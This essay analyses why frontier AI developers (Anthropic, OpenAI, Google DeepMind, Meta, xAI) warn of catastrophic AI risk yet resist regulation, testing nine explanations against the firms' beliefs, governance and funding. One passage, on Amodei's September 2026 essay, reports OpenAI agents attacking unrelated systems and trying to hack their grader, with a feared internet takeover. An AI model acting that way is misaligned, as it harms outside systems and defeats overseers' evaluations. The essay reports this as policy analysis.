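# What differences among AI developers show about the gap between their risk warnings and their policy positions

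## The gap, the explanations offered for it, and how comparing firms can test them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them have said that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control, either through human misuse or through AI systems acting on their own. Some of these companies have also opposed, weakened or declined to support laws aimed at that danger. Critics tend to call this hypocrisy. The companies usually answer that the particular law was bad, and outside observers have proposed other explanations.

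The five developers that matter most for this question are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which later became part of SpaceX and was renamed SpaceXAI). They differ in what their leaders believe, where their money comes from, and how close they are to the front of the field. If they also respond differently to proposed government rules, those differences can help show which explanations are right.

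### The 2023 statement and the complaint about it

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk* for experts and public figures to sign. The one-sentence statement reads that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include the chief executives of three of the five firms, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Many of their senior colleagues also signed, as did two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu.

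The absences are informative too. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) the organizers pointed out that no leaders from Meta had signed. Musk did not endorse the sentence either, according to Pixel Envy's *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a ‘Risk of Extinction’*, a blog post from the time. In his case this can hardly be for lack of alarm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 treaty proposal, quotes him calling AI *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)

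 notes, "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization."

The sentence named a priority but proposed no policy. Two months earlier, Musk and others had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and Altman had criticized that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause." Fortune (2023) observed that the new statement had even less nuance but had dropped the contentious pause. A chief executive could therefore sign the statement and later oppose any given bill without contradicting its wording. The organizers clearly hoped it would lead to more. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, said in the release that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place."

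On June 20, 2023, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described documents about the EU's draft AI Act that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In September 2022 OpenAI had argued in a seven-page white paper sent to EU officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high risk," a label that carries duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight. Google and Microsoft had pressed for much the same thing. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the wording OpenAI disliked and put a shorter list of duties on "foundation models." Altman had spent a month touring capitals to call for global regulation, and in May he had asked Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful systems. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now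 paraphrased the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate." OpenAI replied that it had commented at the request of policymakers and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

Campaigners have repeated the charge ever since. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees*, an undated list, contrasts Amodei's warnings of large-scale destruction with Anthropic's lobbying in California, and OpenAI's professed support for AI regulation with its lobbying in Europe. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and dozens of other companies published a letter about a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. They asked governments to fund cyber defense, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen answered in its *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* that a threat worth urgent government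 action is also "serious enough to demand binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability."

Branch's inference also depends on the premise that the proposed rules would reduce the threat. Much of the argument between the firms and their critics is about that premise.

### What counts as a gap

A belief-policy gap exists when a firm says that AI poses a catastrophic risk but opposes, weakens or withholds support from binding rules aimed at that risk. To apply this consistently to several firms, one needs a coding rule. A firm shows a gap only if all of the following hold:

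1. The firm, or the person who runs it, has said in public that AI poses a catastrophic risk.
2. Lawmakers or regulators have proposed or adopted a rule with legal force whose purpose is to reduce that risk.
3. In the same period, while the warning still stands, the firm opposes the rule, seeks changes that would weaken it, or withholds its support.

Each condition leaves some room for judgment. A ten-year-old remark that nobody at the firm has repeated is poor evidence of what the firm accepts now. An amendment that clarifies a duty without reducing it does not weaken a rule. Silence is the hardest case because no company comments on every bill. It is reasonable to count silence only where a bill was prominent enough for rivals to take sides, and even then it is a much milder form of resistance than a lobbying campaign.

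The rule excludes Meta, whose leaders did not sign the 2023 statement. A company that does not accept the risk may be wrong about it, but has no gap to explain when it fights a bill about that risk. OpenAI's European lobbying, which started the argument, is also a doubtful example. Most of it took place in 2022, before Altman signed. More importantly, the dispute was largely over matters such as AI text that could pass for human writing and the use of AI to draft job descriptions and exam questions. Someone who thinks AI might end civilization can consistently think that a tool for writing job descriptions is not high risk.

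This gap is often confused with a second one, the belief-conduct gap, in which a firm says AI poses a catastrophic risk but takes few precautions itself. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish safety frameworks. By late 2025, eight of the twenty had not kept the promise, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that firms neglect such precautions because catastrophes are rare and uncertain, so spending money to prevent them gives a firm no reliable advantage over its competitors. Companies do spend heavily on fixing the everyday errors that customers notice.

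A firm can have one gap without the other. A careful firm might oppose a law because it thinks its own precautions are better, and a careless one might endorse a law that it expects never to pass. ControlAI's list doesn't separate the two gaps. It puts Anthropic's lobbying next to its release of a model that beat competitors' models after Anthropic had promised not to push capabilities forward. The release is evidence about conduct, but it does little to explain why a firm would resist a rule that also applied to its competitors.

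### Nine explanations

Frontier models are extremely expensive to train, and a firm that cannot fund them from its own profits has to keep attracting outside investment. The investor pressure explanation is that firms resist rules because of this dependence, since a law that might delay a release or create large liabilities makes the next funding round harder. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in an open letter, reported by Barrabi (2024), that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight." If dependence on investors is the cause, the gap should be widest at firms that rely on outside capital, grow around funding rounds and stock market listings, and be narrower at a laboratory with a rich parent company. The letter does not quite support this explanation, because its signers included staff of Google DeepMind,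 which has such a parent, and the financial incentives it describes could include wanting profits as well as needing investors.

Firms may instead be waiting for evidence because they believe binding rules should follow demonstrated dangers. A respectable form of this view appears in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which discusses both evidence-based policy and evidence-generating policy, roughly meaning rules that produce the information later rules will need. The notorious form dates to December 1953, when, as *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) recounts, American tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the findings on smoking by asking for more research. A firm that is sincerely waiting should accept disclosure and testing requirements early, since these generate evidence,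 and should stop resisting stricter rules once a danger has been demonstrated. All firms that hold this view should change position at about the same time. If a firm fights disclosure rules, or asks for a higher standard of proof after each incident, it is probably following the tobacco executives' strategy.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recounts that Musk has indicated he joined the race to build superintelligence because it would go ahead without him. This may well be true, but it is also a very convenient belief for someone who would like to build superintelligence. Motivated reasoning is the explanation that leaders sincerely come to believe what suits their firm, for example that the world is safer if they lead than if a rival does. If this explanation is right, the gap should appear at firms that see themselves as the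 responsible developer, and mainly over rules that could make them lose the lead. Leaders' opinions should shift after their interests shift, and employees who leave and no longer have a stake should become friendlier to regulation. Motivated and unmotivated believers sound the same, so timing is about the only way to tell them apart.

The separate departments explanation holds that in a large company, researchers voice the warnings while lobbyists with other aims, who may never have spoken to them, set the policy positions. Google is the most obvious candidate, since Hassabis and other DeepMind leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk while Google was lobbying to lighten the AI Act's burden on large providers. If the explanation is right, the gap should be common at big companies with an established lobbying operation and rare at firms where one executive handles both subjects.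 It should also close when the chief executive takes personal charge of a policy question. OpenAI in 2023 fits this badly. Altman himself was giving the warnings, and Perrigo notes that he also told reporters in May that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, before withdrawing the remark.

Suppose two firms both regard their race as dangerous. If one slows down and the other does not, the first loses customers, and the danger barely falls because its rival builds the same system slightly later. So both continue, although each would prefer that both slowed. The collective action explanation is that firms accept limits that bind every rival and reject limits that bind only some. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes worried developers as being in this position and argues that only coordination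 among all relevant companies and governments would get them out of it. If this explanation is right, policy positions should vary more by rule than by firm. Every firm that accepts the risk should resist narrow rules and support broad ones, and the gap should shrink as coverage widens. No law binds every developer on earth, so a firm can always object that some rival is exempt. A fair test is therefore whether the firm supports the broadest rule actually available.

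The explanation firms themselves favor is disagreement over instruments, meaning that they accept the risk but think a given rule is badly designed. This can be reasonable. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator because AI firms might come to dominate it, and because other threatened interests, from lawyers to the healthcare industry, would press it to protect them from competition. OpenAI's white paper raised at least one objection of this type, asking that providers be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first waiting for a lengthy official assessment. A firm with real design objections should support some binding rules, propose workable substitutes for those it opposes, and drop its opposition when legislators fix the faults it named. The gap between its warnings and its positions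 should vary with the details of each bill, and firms with similar finances may well disagree. A Commission source told Perrigo that at a meeting in June 2022 OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like." This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the white paper, which made specific proposals, followed three months later.

Some critics argue that the warnings are insincere and that talk of catastrophe is marketing or positioning. Kayser-Bril argues that such talk drew politicians away from documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and let the companies present themselves as the only people able to control their creations. The executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 did not observe one themselves, though a sincere firm caught in a collective action problem would not have stopped alone either. If the insincere warnings account is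 right, we should expect firms to warn freely but resist any rule that would burden them. Their warnings should also grow louder when rules on present harms are pending and fade when they stop being useful. However, Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed. And if warnings are good marketing, it is odd that Meta's leaders passed up the chance to sign one.

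Another explanation is regulatory capture, in which firms seek rules that burden smaller competitors more than themselves. The theory comes from the economist George Stigler, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) as holding that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry." A compliance department costs large and small companies similar amounts, but a large company can spread that cost over far more revenue. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warns that safety standards or limits on computing power could keep new entrants out in this way. If the theory is right, large firms should show no gap between their warnings and their positions on rules that cover everyone, and should resist rules that exempt small developers or shift duties onto the biggest. Google and Microsoft's lobbying in Europe fits this prediction fairly well, since it aimed to shift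 the burden from companies that build AI to those that apply it. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulation rather than seeking new barriers.

Finally, a firm's attitude may depend on its market position. On this view, leaders welcome limits because limits preserve their lead, and firms that are behind reject them because they still need to catch up. If so, the gap should appear among the firms that are behind, and a firm should change its position when its rank changes. The prediction for any particular rule depends on which firms the rule would slow. The 2023 pause letter asked laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's model and the best then available, which would have stopped the leader while its competitors caught up. Musk, who signed the letter,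 had no competing model at the time. A licensing rule that applies to every new frontier model would have the opposite effect.

| Explanation | Which firms should show a gap | When, or over which rules | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor pressure | Those that depend on outside capital | Around funding rounds and listings; rules that delay releases or add liability | Firms with equal capital needs split; self-funded firms resist just as much |
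| Waiting for evidence | All that hold the view, together | Before a danger is demonstrated; strict rules, but not disclosure | Resistance continues after the evidence arrives |
| Motivated reasoning | Those that see themselves as the safest leader | After their interests change; rules that threaten their lead | Views stay fixed when interests change |
| Separate departments | Large firms with established lobbying operations | Until the chief executive takes charge | The same person warns and opposes |
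| Collective action | All that accept the risk | Rules that leave out some rivals | Firms fight the broadest rule available |
| Disagreement over instruments | Varies with each firm's judgment | Rules with specific faults; ends when lawmakers fix them | New objections replace the old ones |
| Insincere warnings | Those that warn most | Any rule with a real cost | A firm backs a costly rule that could pass |
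| Regulatory capture | Large, established firms | Rules that spare small developers | Large firms back rules that bind only themselves |
| Market position | Firms that are behind | Limits that preserve the leader's advantage; reverses when rank changes | Leaders resist such limits, or laggards welcome them |

### How comparison can separate them

Nobody can assign investors to AI companies at random and then see which companies oppose a bill, and there are too few companies for statistics. Political scientists have long worked with this problem because they rarely have more than a handful of countries to study. In *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, Lijphart (1971) gave the standard account of it as a problem of many variables and a small number of cases. He advised looking for cases that are similar in most respects but differ in the one under study.

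Comparing firms in this way follows what John Stuart Mill called the method of difference. If two firms are alike in most ways but act differently, whatever they share cannot by itself account for the difference, so the cause should lie among the things they do not share. OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious pair to compare, since both are specialist AI developers whose leaders signed the 2023 statement and both rely on outside money. If they take opposite sides on a bill, the simple version of the investor-pressure explanation becomes hard to defend. Investor pressure could still influence both firms, with some other factor leading one of them to take a different position.

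The reverse design compares very different firms that act alike. *Small n-Methods*, a textbook chapter, calls the two designs most-similar-systems and most-different-systems. If a company that funds AI from advertising revenue and a start-up funded by venture capital both oppose the same rule, dependence on investors is not necessary for resistance. This comparison is better at eliminating explanations than at confirming them, because two firms can reach the same position for unrelated reasons. Meta might oppose a bill because its leaders doubt the danger, while OpenAI might oppose it because of its investors.

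One can also compare a firm with itself before and after something changes. Lijphart thought that this generally controls for other factors better than comparing two similar cases, and cited a study of parties and interest groups in Germany under the Weimar and Bonn republics. For AI firms, the useful changes are a large funding round, the loss of a technical lead, a serious incident, or an amendment that grants what the firm had asked for. Several of the nine explanations make their most precise predictions about such changes. The explanations based on waiting for evidence and on market position both imply that a firm will change its stance, but for different reasons and at different times. The control is never perfect, because, as Lijphart conceded, a country is not really the same at different times, and this is even more true of an AI company after two years.

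Mill thought that politics does not offer sufficiently similar cases and called the use of his method there "completely out of the question." Lijphart answered that this standard is too strict and that researchers should get as close to it as they can. He also warned against rejecting a hypothesis because of one case that does not fit. In a comparison of five firms, a single exception can seem decisive, but the explanations are claims about tendencies. If investor pressure accounts for four firms but not the fifth, the explanation is weaker but may still be the best one for the four.

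He also suggested practical remedies. One is to find more cases, which here means following the same five firms through several rules instead of a single bill. Another is to combine variables that measure nearly the same thing, such as a need for new capital and a plan to go public. Recording how strongly a firm resisted also helps, because silence, a critical letter and a large campaign donation are different outcomes, and a stronger cause should produce stronger resistance.

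### Weighing the evidence, with an example

Comparison narrows the field, but it seldom leaves one explanation standing. What remains is to judge how well each survivor accounts for the details: who said what, in which order, and what happened after the firm got its way. Political scientists call this process tracing. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, set out how to do it with probabilities. For two explanations H1 and H2 and a piece of evidence E, Bayes' rule in its odds form is:

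P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)]

The term on the left is the odds of H1 against H2 after seeing the evidence, and the first term on the right is the odds before seeing it. The second term on the right, the likelihood ratio, is how many times as probable the evidence is if H1 is true as it is if H2 is true. Even striking evidence barely changes the odds if it is about equally probable under both explanations, because the ratio is then near 1.

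Rival explanations need to be specific. Fairfield and Charman imagine a murder at which detectives find suspect A's glove. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but weak evidence if the other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it. Likewise, asking whether investor pressure explains a firm's behavior "or not" is too vague to answer. The question has to be whether it explains that behavior better than a specific rival, such as disagreement over policy instruments.

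Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms with similar capital needs take opposite sides on a bill. The probability of such a split might be 0.2 if investor pressure drives policy positions, since similar pressure makes a split surprising, and 0.5 if the firms disagree over policy instruments, since reasonable people read bills differently. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, so even odds become 2.5 to 1 in favor of disagreement over instruments. If these were the only two possibilities, the probability of that explanation would rise from 50% to about 71%.

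This is a modest shift, and later evidence can undo it. Suppose that legislators then make every change the opposing firm requested, and the firm still opposes the bill. Assume that, given the earlier split, this has a probability of 0.6 under investor pressure and 0.15 under disagreement over instruments. The new ratio is 0.25, so the odds in favor of disagreement over instruments fall to 0.625 to 1, which puts investor pressure ahead by 1.6 to 1. Because this one later fact outweighs the original comparison, it is worth finding out what firms did after an amendment as well as before it.

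The result also depends on the starting odds. A reader who began at 3 to 1 in favor of investor pressure would still favor it by 1.2 to 1 after considering only the split. Fairfield and Charman suggest that where people disagree about the starting odds, an analyst can use equal ones, try several, or report only the likelihood ratio and let readers apply their own odds. They acknowledge that the numbers for this sort of evidence are partly arbitrary. Changing 0.2 to 0.3 in the example lowers the ratio from 2.5 to about 1.7. The main benefit of doing the arithmetic is probably that people have to say where they disagree. Two analysts who reach different verdicts on OpenAI may find that they disagree only about how surprising one letter was.

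An explanation that fits the evidence better than one rival may still fit it worse than another. The split between the two firms might be even more likely under the market position explanation, if one firm is ahead and the other behind. The formula also strictly requires explanations that exclude each other, and these nine do not. Fairfield and Charman solve this by treating mixtures as separate hypotheses, so that "mostly investor pressure, with some real design objections" is compared with each single-cause explanation. This is more realistic, but the number of hypotheses grows quickly without any added evidence to distinguish them.

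### Where the method is weak

There are only five firms to test nine explanations against. Following the firms through many rules adds observations, but observations of the same firm are not independent. A firm that opposed one bill has lobbyists, allies and past statements that make it more likely to oppose the next, whatever its original reason was.

Firms also differ in several relevant traits at once. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement and the company funds its AI from its own profits, while Anthropic's leaders signed and the company needs investors. If the two take different sides, either belief or funding could be the cause, and comparing them can't show which. Google DeepMind is especially useful here because its leaders signed and its parent company is rich. But it is only one firm, and Google is also the one with a large, long-standing lobbying operation, so what it does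 may reflect that instead.

Firms' positions are also not independent of one another. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, which Lijphart mentions in a footnote. Societies copy customs from one another, so if ten societies share a custom, one may have invented it and the other nine copied it. AI companies watch each other closely, and some lobby through the same trade associations. One firm's endorsement can make a bill look likely to pass, which changes the calculation for the others. If five firms oppose a bill, each may have reached its own judgment, or most may have followed one firm's.

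The most serious weakness of comparing firms this way is that it uses public statements as a proxy for beliefs. Signing a 22-word sentence has almost no consequences for the signer, and a chief executive's signature does not show what the board thinks. A firm that warns insincerely is coded as having a gap even though it has no belief to contradict, while a firm whose leaders worry in private but stay quiet in public is coded as consistent. Statements that have consequences for the speaker deserve more weight. Examples include testimony under oath, internal documents that nobody expected to become public, and warnings that annoy the firm's own investors, but these are much rarer than signatures.

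## What the five firms say about the risk, who controls them and who funds them

Testing the explanations requires knowing what the firms' leaders think of the risk, who can overrule them, where the money comes from, and which firm is ahead. Several of these facts changed between 2023 and 2026. Anthropic went from a loss-making private company to one of the most valuable listed companies in the world, and Altman grew calmer about the risk before he backed a slowdown. A description of a firm that was accurate at the time of a 2024 bill can therefore be out of date for a 2026 bill.

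### What Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk have said

Amodei's warnings have become stronger. In July 2023 he told the US Senate that within two to three years AI could help people create bioweapons. In early 2025 he called an international AI summit in Paris a "missed opportunity" and said that Anthropic worried mostly about threats to the lives of millions. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, collects such statements by AI executives.

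In January 2026 Amodei published an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the concerns familiar but the language sometimes starker and the timelines sometimes shorter than before. Amodei now expected AI as capable as humans within two years. Kahn also called the essay a "novella-length marketing message," because the work that makes Anthropic's models safe also makes them reliable, and businesses pay for reliability. He did not think this made Amodei insincere. A warning that helps sales is weak evidence either way, because sincere and cynical executives are about equally likely to give one.

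In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a whole day to greet another tree. His position changed more on September 12, 2026, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

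This was a change of mind about the remedy more than about the danger. Amodei wrote in the same essay that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Someone who fears a catastrophe can consistently oppose a pause as long as he thinks it would be useless.

The timing also suited Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes but is "not worried enough to delay going public." However, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, which asked the US government to support work on ways of slowing down, so the idea did not start with Amodei.

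Six weeks after the essay, Anthropic had to describe the same danger to potential investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before listing its shares. The filing, dated October 26, says that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A warning to a firm's own investors should be stronger evidence of what the firm believes than a signature on an open letter, but it is somewhat weaker than it seems because a company that leaves out a risk invites lawsuits later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who takes extinction risk very seriously, complains that the filing mentions that risk only briefly and plays down what Anthropic would give up for safety. By his account, the filing also presents AI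 that improves AI as the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Amodei had just given AI that improves AI as his first reason for slowing down.

Altman, by contrast, sounded less alarmed for a while. In 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and wrote that OpenAI would act as if the risks were existential. That year he also asked Congress for an agency to license powerful models. In May 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he wrote the same year, he predicted that living through the period in which AI overtakes people would feel "impressive but manageable."

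It is hard to say what caused this. OpenAI needed far more capital in 2025 than in 2023, and that need should encourage motivated reasoning. Washington had also turned against AI regulation, so an insincere firm would have had less reason to issue warnings. Or Altman may have found two years without a disaster reassuring. But the company kept issuing warnings. In November 2025 it said that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people) as "potentially catastrophic," and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down at some point. OpenAI therefore still meets the first condition for a gap in 2025, though more because of its documents than its chief executive's statements.

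Hassabis's warnings have changed little since October 2023, when he said that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change and must not delay its response in the same way. In 2025 he compared AI to nuclear energy, put human-level AI a "handful of years away," and called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous." Google's leaders do not talk this way, and Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said in Paris in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. Google DeepMind also warns of severe risks in a company document, the Frontier Safety Framework, which it extended in 2025 to cover what the institute calls "rogue AI."

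Musk has warned about AI for longer than any of them, having called it humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. In September 2023 he told senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero." A year later, at a summit in Saudi Arabia, he put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20%. By November 2025 he was predicting that AI, not humans, would be in charge in the long term, though he presented this more as a forecast than as a reason to act. xAI has published a safety framework, but its other corporate communications don't discuss extreme risks, so the evidence that the firm accepts the risk comes mostly from its owner.

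Altman and Musk backed Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Hassabis also backed it that day. He had signed the 2023 statement as Google DeepMind's chief executive, and *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) describes him as its chair.

### Meta before and after August 2026

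For years Meta's leaders were the best-known skeptics in the industry. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called worries about existential risk "complete B.S." in October 2024, and the company's president of global affairs likened them to a moral panic. Zuckerberg was milder, saying in a 2024 podcast that the focus on bioweapons made "a lot of sense," but he put deception by AI among "longer-term theoretical risks." He said his main worry was an untrustworthy government or company having very strong AI.

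Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that Zuckerberg signed on August 10, 2026, gives his views at much greater length. It lists several concerns that he says Meta is working on, including cyberattacks, biological misuse, government tyranny, and whether humanity can keep control of superintelligence.

He recommends humility about biological weapons because there are few precedents. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a scale that mattered, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. He says the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to appear, which is a fairly pure form of the waiting-for-evidence position.

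Zuckerberg's account of losing control is more specific. An AI system that can improve itself might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity. It could then produce more intelligence than everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computers. Zuckerberg wants to prevent any single system from gaining that advantage. AI companies would devote most of their computing power to goals chosen by ordinary users, and billions of people would have agents that compete with and check one another. He thinks several laboratories might also reach self-improvement at about the same time and so limit one another's power.

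He therefore ranks concentrated power first among the dangers. The essay's worst scenario is a laboratory that trains powerful models and keeps them to itself, even in the name of safety. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said more bluntly that he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about any specific risk that others raise.

Zuckerberg's argument is weakest on biology. His examples come from courtrooms and computer security, where giving both sides better tools might well make everyone safer. A defender against a new pathogen needs a vaccine that takes months to test and manufacture, while the attacker has to succeed only once. Zuckerberg partly concedes this by asking regulators to approve new treatments faster.

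Meta's Mark Zuckerberg acknowledges the risk, ranks it below concentrated power, and believes that wide distribution is the cure. In 2024, "denies the risk" was a fair description of LeCun and a slight exaggeration for Zuckerberg. It has been inaccurate since August 2026.

Meta shows no belief-policy gap on either description. If Zuckerberg mentions the danger mainly to explain why it is manageable, he can oppose a law about it without contradicting himself. If he does accept that the danger is catastrophic, he also believes that it comes from concentration and that rules restricting releases make concentration worse, so opposing those rules follows from his beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. The coding rule also requires the warning and the resistance to fall in the same period, and everything Meta did about AI laws before August 2026 came before the essay.

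A gap between Meta's warnings and its policy positions could still open if it opposed a law letting outsiders inspect the models that laboratories use only internally. Such a law would target the scenario Zuckerberg calls most dangerous and would not have to delay anyone's access to AI, so Meta would have trouble explaining its opposition.

### Who can overrule the chief executive

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must legally weigh a stated public purpose against profit. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the company's seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Public shareholders together hold the other 49.9% of the vote, however many shares they own. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share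 votes the way the public did. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days.

The founders' share counts only in the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The trustees choose their own successors. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; the former central banker Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

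Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest outside owners, hold shares with no vote on general matters. So if investors press Anthropic to resist laws, they would have to use its need for their money, its contracts or its share price rather than votes. Several of Anthropic's suppliers have contracts that set when it can draw on promised financing, though Zinner notes that this does not show that any of them has used those rights to pressure the firm.

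OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit company under it, which it turned into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors and took a stake of about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's. The change also replaced capped returns with ordinary shares, which made it easier to raise money. On paper, OpenAI now resembles Anthropic, where a body with no duty to maximize profit also picks most or all of the board. If the two firms take opposite sides on a bill, the existence of such a body cannot explain the difference, though the people on it might.

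Google DeepMind has no equivalent. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the laboratory belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) says it is unclear which internal body could halt a release without executive leadership's agreement. Hassabis signed the extinction statement, but other people can set Google's policy positions, as the separate departments explanation requires.

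Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. In the August essay he announced that the independent board would gain the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He said that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. This is a real concession, and he encouraged other companies to copy it. But shareholders elect the board, so he could use his majority to replace directors who displeased him.

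xAI answers to Musk. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, absorbed it in early 2026, which gave xAI's outside investors shares in a much larger business. The merger did not create any separate body with a say over AI safety.

### Who pays

Anthropic relied on investors throughout the period covered here, but much less by the end. In January 2026 Kahn described it as hugely unprofitable, with a plan to break even by the end of 2028. In May it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. In September Karpf noted that it had had two profitable quarters in a row. Mowshowitz reports that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion and that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised in total.

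Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports proceeds of about $93.5 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an affiliate of the chipmaker TSMC. The offering price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) calls the sale the largest listing ever by initial proceeds.

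Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, at roughly $900 billion over many years, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months from the end of September. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts future leases alone at $417 billion. The $131 billion and the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic kept from the share sales add up to about $248 billion, which is about three and a half times what it owes in those twelve months and a little over a quarter of its total commitments. Anthropic can therefore go some time without a new funding round, but it will need growing revenue or more capital to cover the rest.

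The founders' personal stakes grew too. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave him with about $4 billion. A person can become as attached to the success of a company whose profits will fund his charities as to one whose profits he will keep, so the motivated reasoning explanation does not require greed.

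OpenAI was still private in December 2026. Its biggest backers include Microsoft and the Japanese group SoftBank. In June it said that it had confidentially filed to list its shares but that "it may be a while," as quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has lowered its target for a private valuation to $1.25 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic depended on investors in much the same way from 2024 until the autumn of 2026, but since November OpenAI has been the more dependent of the two.

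Google and Meta can fund AI largely from advertising and their other businesses, so neither has to persuade venture capitalists that its next model will arrive on time. Their shareholders can sell, but those who invested mainly for search or social media have less reason to do so over an AI law.

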